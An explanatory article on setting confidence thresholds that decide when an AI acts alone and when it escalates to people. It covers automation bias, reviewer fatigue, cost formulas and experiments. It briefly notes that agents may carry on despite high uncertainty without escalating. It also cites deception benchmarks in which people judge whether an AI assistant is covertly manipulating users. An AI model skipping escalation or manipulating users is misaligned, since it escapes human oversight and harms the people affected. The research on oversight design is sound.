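# Confidence thresholds for dividing decisions between AI and people, and the evidence on automation bias and escalation fatigue

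## What a confidence threshold decides, and what can go wrong with the person behind it

An AI system that makes the same kind of decision many times a day can settle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. A confidence threshold is the number that separates the two groups.

On a discussion site that uses AI to moderate comments, for example, a user reports a comment and the system decides whether to remove it. The system also gives a confidence score from 0 to 1, which is its estimate of how likely the decision is to be right. Software applies the decision at once if the score is at or above the threshold. Otherwise, the comment joins a queue for a human moderator to decide. Passing a case to a person in this way is called escalation.

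Without an explicit rule of this kind, a system may never hand a case over to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that automated systems will pass unusual cases to people. A system can register high uncertainty and still carry on. AI agents carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, and *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) notes that each command an agent runs without asking is already a choice not to escalate.

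### From deciding everything to asking about everything

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 reported comments arrive each day and that the scores turn out to be accurate.

| Confidence score | Comments a day | Share the AI gets right | Wrong AI decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 600 | 98% | 12 |
| 0.80 to just under 0.95 | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| 0.65 to just under 0.80 | 100 | 72% | 28 |
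| Under 0.65 | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| All comments | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |

With the threshold at 0, the AI decides all 1,000 comments and gets 100 wrong. At 0.80, moderators receive 200 comments and the AI decides the other 800, getting 32 wrong. At 0.95, moderators receive 400 and the AI gets 12 of the other 600 wrong. With the threshold above every score, moderators decide all 1,000, so the AI saves no labour and any errors are the moderators' own.

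Escalating more cases quickly brings diminishing returns. The 200 least confident cases contain 68 of the AI's errors, the next 200 contain 20, and the remaining 600 contain 12. Even among the 200 least confident cases, the AI would have decided 132 correctly, so most of the moderators' work there changes nothing. Moderators also make mistakes, and if they get one in ten of those 200 cases wrong, the site ends the day with 52 errors at a threshold of 0.80, rather than the 32 it would have if they made none.

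Confidence is the system's estimated probability that its decision is correct, not the probability that the item belongs to a given category. If a system puts the chance that a comment is abusive at 0.03 and therefore leaves it up, its confidence in that decision is 0.97.

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. If a calibrated screening system clears 1,000 mammograms with a confidence score of 0.99, about 10 of those decisions will be wrong. If 50 are wrong, the system is overconfident, and a hospital that relies on the score lets through five times as many errors as it planned for.

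The escalation rate is the share of cases that go to people, and coverage is the share the AI decides alone. On the discussion site, a threshold of 0.80 gives an escalation rate of 20% and coverage of 80%. A coding agent, which writes and runs software on a developer's computer, might run 40 commands in a session and ask permission for 6 of them, which is an escalation rate of 15%.

The cost ratio is the cost of one wrong decision divided by the cost of one human review. If a wrongly deleted folder takes half an hour to restore and a permission request takes 30 seconds to read, the ratio is 60. For the comments it might be 5. A higher ratio justifies a higher threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's formula, which assumes calibrated scores, gives a best threshold of 0.80 for a ratio of 5 and about 0.98 for a ratio of 60.

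An agent that receives no threshold still behaves as though it had one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on cases drawn from hotel bookings, loan applications, Wikipedia comments and film ratings. Each case came with a note on how accurately a simple statistical rule predicted the outcome in similar cases. The model made its own prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers estimated the stated accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This was 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100%, which means that the model tended to escalate even when the stated accuracy was close to 100%. Neither size nor architecture predicted a model's threshold. Eight models are a small sample, and newer ones will have other values, but a gap of 38 points between two models from one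 family is a good reason to set the threshold outside the model and measure how the model responds to it.

### Origins in cheque reading and in the cockpit

The threshold is older than language models. In 1957 C. K. Chow, then at the computer maker Burroughs, worked out the best design for a machine to read characters printed on cheques and other business documents. Poor printing made some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine refuse to decide. He assigned a cost to every error, refusal and correct reading, and derived the rule with the lowest expected cost. In 1970, by then at IBM, he simplified the rule so that the machine rejects a character when the probability of its most likely reading falls below 1 − t, where t is the cost of a rejection on a scale from 0 for a correct reading to 1 for an error. On that scale t is the inverse of the cost ratio, so the rule gives the same threshold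 as the 2026 formula. Chow also proved that, under the best rule, each further rejection removes fewer errors than the one before, as in the comment example. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted both papers. Later work such as *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the cost-based model, though the 1957 paper already included the costs.

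The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied how human judgment changed as flight computers took over navigation and fault detection. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on that work, divides the resulting mistakes into two groups. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence in plain view. Airlines and regulators had introduced the aids to reduce human error, but Skitka was concerned that the aids also created new opportunities for it. *Humans and Automation*, by Parasuraman and Riley, treats the same problem as one form of "misuse", their word for relying on automation too much.

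For a long time the two lines of research had little to do with each other. In Chow's model, rejected characters went to "rescan or manual inspection" at a fixed penalty, and the model did not cover what happened next. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju likewise define the human's answer as correct, so in their model an escalated case takes some labour and never goes wrong. That simplification is reasonable for deriving a threshold, but it leaves out the human errors that worried the aviation researchers.

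### What the reviewer is asked to do

How much can go wrong depends on the reviewer's job, and systems with the same threshold can give the reviewer quite different jobs.

A reviewer may decide the case unaided. The moderator sees the reported comment and the site's rules, but not the AI's verdict. A wrong verdict therefore cannot sway the moderator, although the comment's presence in the queue does reveal that the system was unsure. The review takes as long as it would without AI, but it gives the site an independent second opinion, which it can compare with the AI's decision to find out how often each is right.

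Other reviewers see the AI's answer before they decide, as a radiologist does when reading a mammogram with the software's assessment beside it. The reviewer still makes the final decision, but how much their review adds varies. In 2017 the police in Durham, in the north of England, began using a tool called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements, and wants organisations to treat a system as if it decided alone when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. Agreement between reviewer and AI is also harder to interpret when the reviewer has seen the AI's answer, because the answer may have produced the agreement.

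In a third arrangement, the reviewer only approves or rejects a proposed action. For example, a coding agent might show the developer a command that deletes a folder and wait for approval before running it. The developer doesn't have to work out which command would have been right. Approving takes less effort than rejecting, because a rejection stops the work and hands the problem back to the developer. The request may also have nothing to do with the agent's confidence, since a developer can require approval for every command of a certain type, including many that the agent would get right. The system's limited records also don't show whether the developer is reading the requests, since a 98% approval rate could come from a careful developer supervising a good agent or from one who has stopped reading.

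### Four failures that look alike in the log

A reviewer can approve a bad decision for at least four different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Attributing the error to "automation bias" or "fatigue" is therefore not enough to choose a remedy.

Automation bias is following an automated recommendation (a commission error), or missing something the system failed to flag (an omission error), despite available evidence that the system is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term in much the same sense and keeps this division. Reviewers with this bias tend to repeat the AI's mistakes. Moderators who see the AI's verdicts, for example, will be less accurate on the comments it got wrong than they would be without the verdicts. The effect can appear on the first case of the day and doesn't depend on a long shift or queue. In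 Skitka's simulated flight task, students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to flag, while students without an aid missed an average of 0.18.

A reviewer who handles an escalated case without seeing the AI's answer cannot follow it, so commission errors can occur only in the other two jobs. Omission errors arise within a case the reviewer handles, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software did not mark. It would be a mistake to blame the reviewer for missing a case that the AI decided alone, because that case never reached them. The EDPS notes that operators may also decline to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. They may approve an answer they know is wrong, and the log will look the same as if automation bias had misled them. Training them to spot errors would not help.

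A vigilance decrement is a fall in detection as a long watch goes on, whether or not there is an AI verdict to follow. To check for this, a site could spread seeded test cases, which are comments with a known right answer, evenly through the queue. Moderators with a vigilance decrement might catch nine in ten of these in the first half hour and seven in ten by the third hour, while working at the same pace, and do better again after a break. The older literature can be confusing because Skitka uses "vigilance decrements" for the drop in watchfulness that comes from having an automated aid, however short the session.

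Habituation depends on repetition. A developer reads the first few permission requests carefully, but by the fiftieth identical box clicks "yes" before having time to read the command. The sign is that response times shrink as the same prompt recurs, even when the requests have become more dangerous. Changing the prompt's appearance is a simple test, because a habituated developer will slow down and look, at least for a while, whereas one whose attention has sagged after three hours of watching has less reason to.

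Overload is simpler than any of these, because the reviewer just has too little time per case. If a moderator has 400 working minutes and a threshold of 0.80 sends over 200 comments, each comment can get two minutes. A threshold of 0.95 sends over 400 comments, which leaves one minute for each. If a proper reading takes two minutes, the moderator will make more errors from the start of the shift, and errors will fall again on the day a second moderator joins. An unfinished queue or a run of half-read cases is also a sign of overload. Overload can happen even when the moderator is attentive and has a sound view of the AI.

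In practice the four failures mix. Kahn and colleagues list workload and time pressure among the conditions that can make automation bias worse or, in some cases, milder, so a moderator with one minute instead of two might start to adopt the AI's verdict. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats automation bias and complacency, the habit of checking too little on a machine that usually works, as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part. On that view, the four failures may not be separate mechanisms in the reviewer's mind, but changing one condition at a time can still distinguish them: hiding the AI's answer, moving the case to an earlier hour, altering the prompt, or allowing more time.

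Raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 doubles the moderators' queue, so they must spend less time on each comment or work longer shifts, and the work is more repetitive either way. This can lead to escalation fatigue, the loss of scrutiny as escalated cases accumulate, which is called approval fatigue when the cases are permission prompts. Automation bias does not depend on queue length in the same way, because a moderator who sees the AI's verdict on only ten comments a day can still accept every wrong one.

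## When an intermediate threshold beats full automation and full human review

Reviewers who are tired, rushed or too trusting of the AI make more mistakes, which reduces the benefit of sending them a case. The best threshold therefore depends on the reviewers' accuracy as well as the AI's, and on what errors and reviews cost. Often an intermediate threshold is best, with some cases sent to people and the rest left to the AI, but under some conditions it is best to automate everything or to review everything.

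### The threshold with a perfect reviewer

Take a single case. The AI has made a decision with confidence q, and the score is calibrated, so the decision is right with probability q. An error costs L and a review costs c. If the AI acts alone, the expected cost is the chance of an error times its cost, or (1 − q) × L. If a person who never makes mistakes decides instead, the cost is c, however confident the AI was. Escalating is cheaper when c is less than (1 − q) × L. Dividing both sides by L and rearranging gives the rule:

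escalate if q < 1 − c/L

With a review cost of 1 and an error cost of 20, c/L is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.95. At 0.95 confidence, the AI has a 5% chance of making an error that costs 20, so letting it act alone costs 1 on average, the same as a review. At 0.90, acting alone costs 2 on average, so a review saves 1. At 0.98, acting alone costs 0.40 on average, so a review wastes 0.60.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises as the threshold moves away from this value in either direction. In practice, several thresholds can tie, because moving the threshold changes nothing if no case has a score between the old and new values.

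The costs of an error and a review affect the threshold only through their ratio. If an error costs twice as much as a review, the threshold is 0.5. An AI that chooses the likelier of two answers always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so at that ratio no case is worth reviewing, even if the reviewer is always right.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

If the reviewer errs at rate e, a review costs c for the labour plus e × L for the errors that the reviewer makes. Comparing this with (1 − q) × L gives a lower threshold:

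escalate if q < 1 − c/L − e

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives the rule for software that reads amounts, dates and names from invoices and bank statements. The threshold drops because escalation now replaces the AI's risk of error, 1 − q, with the reviewer's, e, rather than eliminating the risk. The difference between the two has to be large enough to justify the cost of the reviewer's labour.

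If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold in the example falls from 0.95 to 0.85. When the AI's confidence is 0.90, the reviewer is as likely to be wrong as the AI, so a review costs 1 without reducing the chance of an error. The 0.95 threshold, which assumes a perfect reviewer, would still send that case to review.

Reviewer error also limits how far high stakes can raise the threshold. As errors become more serious, c/L shrinks towards zero but e stays the same. With a cost ratio of 100, a perfect reviewer justifies a threshold of 0.99, whereas a reviewer who is 90% accurate justifies 0.89. With a ratio of 1,000, the thresholds are 0.999 and 0.899. However serious an error would be, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time should not take over cases that the AI gets right 95% of the time, because the reviewer would make more errors.

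The rule so far applies when the reviewer's error rate is the same on every case. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) gives a more general version for systems that can pass a case from one AI model to a second at extra cost. The best policy is to pass the case on when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than that cost. Replacing the second model with a person and setting the cost to c/L gives the same rule, except that the person's accuracy can vary by case.

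### The rule applied to 1,000 cases a day

The invented figures below are simpler than those for the reported comments and account for reviewers' errors. The AI decides 1,000 cases a day, and its confidence scores are accurate. Reviewers don't see the AI's answer and are 90% accurate however confident the AI is. A review costs 1 and an error costs 20.

| AI confidence | Cases a day | AI errors | Reviewer errors | Cost if the AI decides | Cost if people decide |
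|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 700 | 14 | 70 | 280 | 2,100 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 40 | 20 | 800 | 600 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 800 | 300 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 94 | 100 | 1,880 | 3,000 |

Full automation makes 94 errors and costs 1,880. Full review makes 100 errors and costs 3,000, since the organisation pays for 1,000 reviews and gets slightly worse decisions. Escalating only the 100 least confident cases leaves 64 errors and costs 1,380. Escalating the 300 least confident leaves 44 errors, 14 by the AI and 30 by reviewers, and costs 1,180. No other threshold is cheaper, and the formula's threshold of 0.85 escalates the same 300 cases.

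The 44 errors are fewer than half as many as either the AI or the reviewers would make alone, because each decides the cases where it is more accurate. The AI is right on 98% of the cases where it is confident, compared with 90% for reviewers. On the rest, reviewers are right 90% of the time and the AI 73%.

Escalating a case saves 20 times the amount by which its score falls below the threshold. The saving is 5 for a case at 0.60 and 1 for a case at 0.80, while reviewing a case at 0.98 loses 2.6. A slightly wrong threshold does little harm because it misplaces only the cases whose scores are close to the right value, and the loss on each is small.

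The number of cases worth escalating depends on the reviewers' accuracy. Reviewers must be more than 85% accurate to justify reviewing cases at 0.80 confidence, and more than 65% accurate for cases at 0.60. A site whose reviewers are 75% accurate should escalate only 100 cases a day, and one whose reviewers are 60% accurate should escalate none.

Sending a set of cases to a reviewer raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases, as Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. They studied a model that uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. Their policy escalated 44% of days, and the model was already right on 93% of those. In simulations, a 95% accurate reviewer raised overall accuracy from 92.7% to 93.6%, but a 90% accurate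 one lowered it to 91.3%. The simulated reviewer made errors at random, whereas a real expert would probably do worse on the difficult days.

### When one of the extremes is cheaper

An intermediate threshold is cheapest in the example because the figures meet several conditions at once. Each row below breaks one condition and leaves the other figures unchanged. The cheapest policy in each row is in bold.

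| Change to the example | AI decides all | Lowest 100 reviewed | Lowest 300 reviewed | People decide all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,880 | 1,380 | **1,180** | 3,000 |
| AI is 98%, 92% and 88% accurate in the three groups | **840** | 900 | 1,180 | 3,000 |
| Errors cost 100 and reviewers are 99.5% accurate | 9,400 | 5,550 | 1,850 | **1,500** |
| AI is 90.6% accurate whatever its score | **1,880** | 1,992 | 2,216 | 3,000 |
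| Reviewers are 97%, 80% and 61% accurate in the three groups | **1,880** | 1,960 | 2,160 | 3,000 |

An intermediate threshold beats both alternatives only if reviewers are more accurate than the AI on uncertain cases and less accurate on confident ones. The reviewers' advantage on uncertain cases must also be large enough to cover the cost of their labour. In the second row, the AI has improved to 88% accuracy on its least confident cases. Reviewers are still two percentage points more accurate there, but full automation is better because a review must improve accuracy by five points to justify its cost when an error costs 20 times as much as a review.

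In the third row, people should decide every case because the threshold is 1 − 0.01 − 0.005, or 0.985, which is above the AI's highest score. This result requires both costlier errors and more accurate reviewers. If errors cost 100 but reviewers are still 90% accurate, the threshold is 0.89. If reviewers are 99.5% accurate but errors still cost 20, it is 0.945. Both thresholds select the same 300 cases as before.

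Average accuracy alone can't show whether an intermediate threshold will help, because the score must also separate the cases more likely to be wrong from the rest. In the fourth row, the AI makes its usual 94 errors, but they are spread evenly, so a case scored 0.60 is no more likely to be wrong than one scored 0.98. Whichever cases the site chooses to review, letting the AI decide costs an average of 1.88 per case and a review costs 3. Each extra review therefore adds 1.12, and the total rises in a straight line from full automation to full review, so no intermediate threshold can beat both. With 99% accurate reviewers, a review would cost only 1.20, so each extra review would lower the total and full review would be best.

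Finally, the reviewers must correctly decide a good share of the cases the AI gets wrong. Of the 200 cases at 0.80, the AI gets 40 wrong. If the reviewers' errors are unrelated to the AI's, they correct 36 of those 40 but introduce errors in 16 of the 160 that the AI had right, which leaves 20 errors in total. But ambiguous cases may be hard for everyone. The reviewers in the last row are also 90% accurate over the whole day, but most of their errors fall on the cases that are hard for the AI. Reviewing 300 cases there takes 300 units of labour and removes one error. An organisation that knows only its reviewers' average accuracy can't tell whether the first or the last row describes its situation, so it has to measure their accuracy on the uncertain cases themselves.

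Even when all these conditions hold, a threshold only determines which of two answers is used. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a medical case in which the software has the patient's vital signs, the doctor has the patient's spoken history, and the correct diagnosis may require both. If a rule assigns each patient to one or the other, its accuracy is a weighted average of theirs, while a model that received the doctor's information as an extra input could be right every time. However, someone has to collect that information, so there is still a labour cost.

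The threshold that minimizes losses may also violate a separate limit on risk. Lonkar would let software decide alone only if its error rate on critical items, with an allowance for sampling uncertainty, stays below a preset maximum. Reviewers need a matching limit. In the original example, a 1% maximum would bar the AI from deciding even its most confident cases, where it errs 2% of the time. All 1,000 cases would then go to people, who err 10% of the time, and errors would rise from 44 to 100.

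### When reviewers see the AI's assessment

The reviewers in the example work unaided. If they see the AI's assessment, their accuracy will depend on that assessment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) replaces the fixed accuracy figure with a curve that relates reviewers' accuracy to the AI's assessment.

Their application is fact-checking. Each statement is true or false, and the AI gives a calibrated probability x that it is true. When the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer, so its accuracy is max(x, 1 − x). V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. To get the most statements right, the designer automates a case if max(x, 1 − x) exceeds V(x) and gives it to a person otherwise.

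Suppose people who see x = 0.95 are right 85% of the time. The AI alone would be right 95% of the time, so it should decide. At x = 0.50 the AI is guessing, and a person who is right 62% of the time should take over. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's accuracy was higher when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69. The running example corresponds to a flat curve with V(x) = 0.90. It also includes the cost of labour, which Agarwal and colleagues leave out of their main rule because they aim only for accuracy. Subtracting c/L from V(x) would account for that cost and widen the range of cases to automate.

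A designer who has the curve does not need to know why people err. People may trust themselves too much, trust the AI too little, or stop trying when the AI seems sure. V(x) reflects the combined effect on accuracy, and the designer can estimate it by showing people the AI's assessments and counting how often they are right.

Automation improves accuracy only where people make poor use of what the AI tells them. A perfectly rational reviewer who sees the AI's assessment would depart from its answer only when they know something that makes a different answer more likely. V(x) would then never fall below max(x, 1 − x), so automation could save labour but could not prevent errors. If better training or a better display led reviewers to use the AI's assessment well, part of the case for automating would disappear.

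The shape of the curve also determines what reviewers should see. If two kinds of case are equally common, with x = 0.40 and x = 0.60, the software can show reviewers the exact figure for each case or only the average, 0.50. Exact figures are better if the average of V(0.40) and V(0.60) is above V(0.50). If the whole curve is convex in this way, the software should show the assessment on every case it passes to a person. The curve can bend the other way if a confident assessment makes people stop checking, and hiding some of the detail can then raise accuracy.

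### The assumption that fatigue would break

Agarwal and colleagues estimate V(x) under one arrangement, in which people see every assessment, and use it to predict accuracy under others. This requires V to stay the same when the designer changes which cases people receive and what they learn about them. People's accuracy must depend only on the probability the AI's message conveys, not on its wording or on how the AI arrived at that probability. For example, people must be as accurate after the message "0.70" as after a message that the AI's assessment is equally likely to be 0.50 or 0.90.

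The assumption holds for a rational reviewer whose information is independent of the AI's, given whether the statement is true. It can also hold for reviewers who consistently give the AI too much or too little weight. It fails when the person and the AI have the same information. Suppose their assessments always match. If the AI reports 0.50, the person's assessment is also 0.50, and the person is right half the time. If the AI reports that its assessment is equally likely to be 0 or 1, without saying which, the person already knows the answer and is always right. The person's accuracy therefore differs even though both reports imply a probability of 0.50.

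Fatigue would break the assumption in a different way. The model has no term for the number of cases a person has already handled. If more cases make reviewers less careful, their accuracy at x = 0.50 depends on the threshold, because the threshold sets the length of the queue. A curve measured on people who handle 100 cases a day will then overstate the accuracy of people who handle 300, even if both groups see identical assessments. The designer can't measure the curve before choosing the threshold, because each depends on the other. The fixed 90% in the running example has the same weakness.

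### Accepting, reviewing or rejecting

Many systems report the probability that an item belongs to a category, such as whether a transaction is fraudulent, rather than confidence in a decision, so they need two thresholds. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Murić and Minton (2026) describe a policy in which software rejects items below a lower threshold, accepts those at or above an upper one, and sends the rest to a person. A single confidence threshold of 0.85 is equivalent to setting these thresholds at 0.15 and 0.85.

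If p is the probability that an item belongs, software that picks the likelier answer is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). Murić and Minton assume a perfect reviewer, so each review removes that many errors on average. A review removes an average of 0.50 errors when p is 0.50 but only 0.02 when p is 0.98. If all errors count equally, a team with a fixed number of reviews should therefore use them on the items with p closest to 0.50.

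When errors have different costs, the review band is no longer centered on a 50% chance of danger. In the salmon example, Yu and colleagues assign illustrative costs of 100 to missing a dangerously warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of safe water needs 99% confidence to stand without review, while a prediction of danger needs only about 67%. The review band therefore runs from a 1% to about a 67% chance of danger, which no single confidence threshold can produce.

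Unequal costs also make it easy to exaggerate what reviewers contribute. The river model's ordinary policy predicts danger whenever the probability exceeds 0.50, which costs about 2.6 units a day. Adjusting that cut-off for the unequal costs reduces the figure to 0.596 without any reviewers, and escalating by confidence to a perfect reviewer reduces it to 0.416. Most of the apparent benefit of human review over the ordinary policy therefore comes from adjusting the cut-off, so a fair test compares an intermediate threshold with the best automatic policy rather than the existing one.

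Chow proved that rejection has diminishing returns, and Murić and Minton found the same pattern when they simulated human review with 10,000 cases and 900 pairs of thresholds. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (what share of accepted items belong) and recall (what share of the items that belong are accepted). When the system's scores clustered evenly near 0 and 1, reviewing 20% of cases gave an F1 of at most about 0.93, and further reviews added less and less. Precision rose sharply with the first few reviews and then levelled off, while recall improved more gradually.

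The amount of review needed also depended on the mix of cases. Systems with scores mostly near 0 needed much more review than those with scores mostly near 1, which did well with little. Murić and Minton attribute this to less confident predictions, but the two sets of simulated scores are mirror images, so they contain equally many uncertain cases. The difference more likely arises because F1 doesn't count correct rejections, so the same number of errors lowers it more when few items belong to the target class.

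They also applied the method to their company's software for deciding whether two records describe the same thing. The estimated F1 was above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to people, because nearly all the scores were very close to 0 or 1. However, they had no correct answers to compare with and calculated the F1 by assuming that the scores were calibrated, so an overconfident system would produce the same estimates.

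Diminishing returns also determine how much extra review capacity is worth. If the team in the running example can handle only 150 cases a day, it should review all 100 at 0.60 and any 50 of those at 0.80, for a total cost of 1,330. Each of the next 150 daily reviews would save 1 unit more than it costs. Beyond 300 reviews a day, extra capacity is worth nothing because the AI decides the remaining cases better.

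## What experiments and deployments show about splitting decisions

Researchers have tested splitting decisions between AI and human reviewers in fact-checking, general question answering and breast-cancer screening. In fact-checking, splitting decisions was more accurate than using either AI or people alone. On a broader set of questions, it improved accuracy by almost nothing. Screening programmes report good results with AI, but in the large German and Swedish studies a radiologist still read every mammogram, so these studies are weaker evidence for automation than they first appear.

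### Five policies for checking facts

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues used short statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of them true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers then calibrated these estimates. Participants were members of the US public who signed up online. They could look things up and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that grew with their accuracy.

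In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability on screen. The researchers derived the accuracy curve V(x) from these judgments and used it to choose which cases to automate and to predict how well several policies would work. In the second stage, about 2,000 new people judged eight statements under each of five policies.

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
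|---|---|---|
| AI decides below 0.33 and above 0.69; people see its probability on the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides up to 0.39 and from 0.68; people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything unaided | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
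| AI decides everything (calculated) | 73.3% | None |

The times are averages over all statements, with automated ones counted as zero. The first policy was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than full automation and 2.6 points more accurate than giving people every statement along with the exact probability. Both differences were statistically significant, but the 0.2-point difference between the two splits was not.

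Showing people the AI's probability added so little because the AI had already decided the statements it was confident about. People received only those it rated between roughly one-third and two-thirds likely to be true, and a probability near 0.50 is almost no help in judging whether a statement is true.

On the confident cases, people who could see the AI's probability did worse than the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. When first-stage participants were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's tendency to give the AI too little weight would add only 0.1 points. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a probability of 0.50, but this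 reduced their accuracy only slightly.

Compared with full human review, the split saved more than half of the checkers' time. Compared with full automation, it gave the site 1.6 more correct answers per 100 statements but took about 33 minutes of human work, or roughly 20 minutes for each error avoided. A site that would not pay for 20 minutes of a checker's time to avoid one error should let the AI decide everything.

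The first-stage curve predicted the accuracy of all five policies to within 1.6 percentage points. The largest error was for unaided people, who were right 68.9% of the time rather than the predicted 67.3%, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also slightly easier for people. People who saw every exact probability were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 73.5% for first-stage participants under the same policy. They also worked faster, perhaps because they had 40 statements to judge instead of 30. Judging 40 statements takes less than an hour, so the experiment can't show how well the split would work over a full shift.

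### Assisting people and routing cases

The five policies combine assistance, which shows a person the AI's answer but leaves the decision with them, and routing, which changes who decides. When people decided everything, assistance raised their accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points but left them a point below the AI. Routing without assistance raised accuracy from 68.9% to 74.7%.

A person assisted by an AI can improve on its answers only by overruling it when it is wrong, and loses a correct answer each time they overrule it by mistake. Under routing, nobody can overrule the AI on its confident cases, so the result depends more on how well the threshold divides cases between the AI and people. The same team can therefore do badly with assistance and well with routing, or the reverse.

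The best-known synthesis of this research, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone. Combinations tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better, and they did worse on decisions than on creating content. In nearly all of these experiments, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The average therefore measures the effect of AI assistance and has little bearing on a policy that stops people from overruling the AI when it is confident.

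### A wider range of questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested routing on a much more varied set of 1,886 questions from nine sources. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and its answer to each question was the most common of 20 attempts. About 420 people, recruited online from a pool with experience of evaluating AI, answered the same questions, and the majority answer counted as the human answer. The researchers left one source out of the routing tests because the AI was already right on 98% of its questions. They used 40% of the remaining questions to fit thresholds for each group of tasks, then tested those thresholds on the other 952.

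| Source of questions | Number tested | People | AI | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY (long texts) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (mixed reasoning) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
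| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The overall gain of 0.4 points is four questions, three from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond. It could easily be chance, since Xu and colleagues calculate that a study of this size had only a 5.4% probability of detecting an effect that small. The split in the table also uses people's confidence in their own answers, so people have to answer a question before the software can choose between their answer and the AI's. A plain threshold on the AI's confidence, which avoids that extra work, scored 69.2%.

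Routing could improve on the AI's score only through the 8.9% of questions that people got right and the AI got wrong. A rule that sent exactly those questions to people would have scored about 78%, but the actual split captured less than a twentieth of the possible gain. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses that no rule could anticipate, especially on yes-or-no questions, but much of the shortfall came from failing to identify the questions that people would get right.

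The difficulty is clearest in the deception tasks, where participants read a conversation with an AI assistant and judged whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In Hidden Agenda, people were good at noticing attempts to manipulate the user, while GPT-5-mini was better at technical threats. A split based on confidence could not take advantage of these different strengths. Across the three deception sources, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so no threshold could pick out the conversations that needed a person.

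Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the 122 test-set questions on which the AI was least confident. Individuals working unaided got 28.4% of these right, compared with 37.7% for the AI.

The first method, top-2 assistance, showed people the AI's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Suggestions helped most when they made an answer quicker to check, for instance by pointing to one hypothesis about a long text. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

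In the second method, subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini broke each question into an average of nearly nine smaller ones. People answered those on which its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and the model then combined all the answers into a final one. This helped with questions that divide naturally into parts. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5% on 16 questions about long texts, but fell from 50% to 8.3% on 12 graduate-level science questions, and the method got none of the 17 deception questions right. The model had divided the conversations by subject, producing questions about topics such as gardening, and nobody was asked whether the assistant was acting suspiciously, so having people answer more of the smaller questions probably wouldn't have helped. The percentages are rough because there were so few questions of each type.

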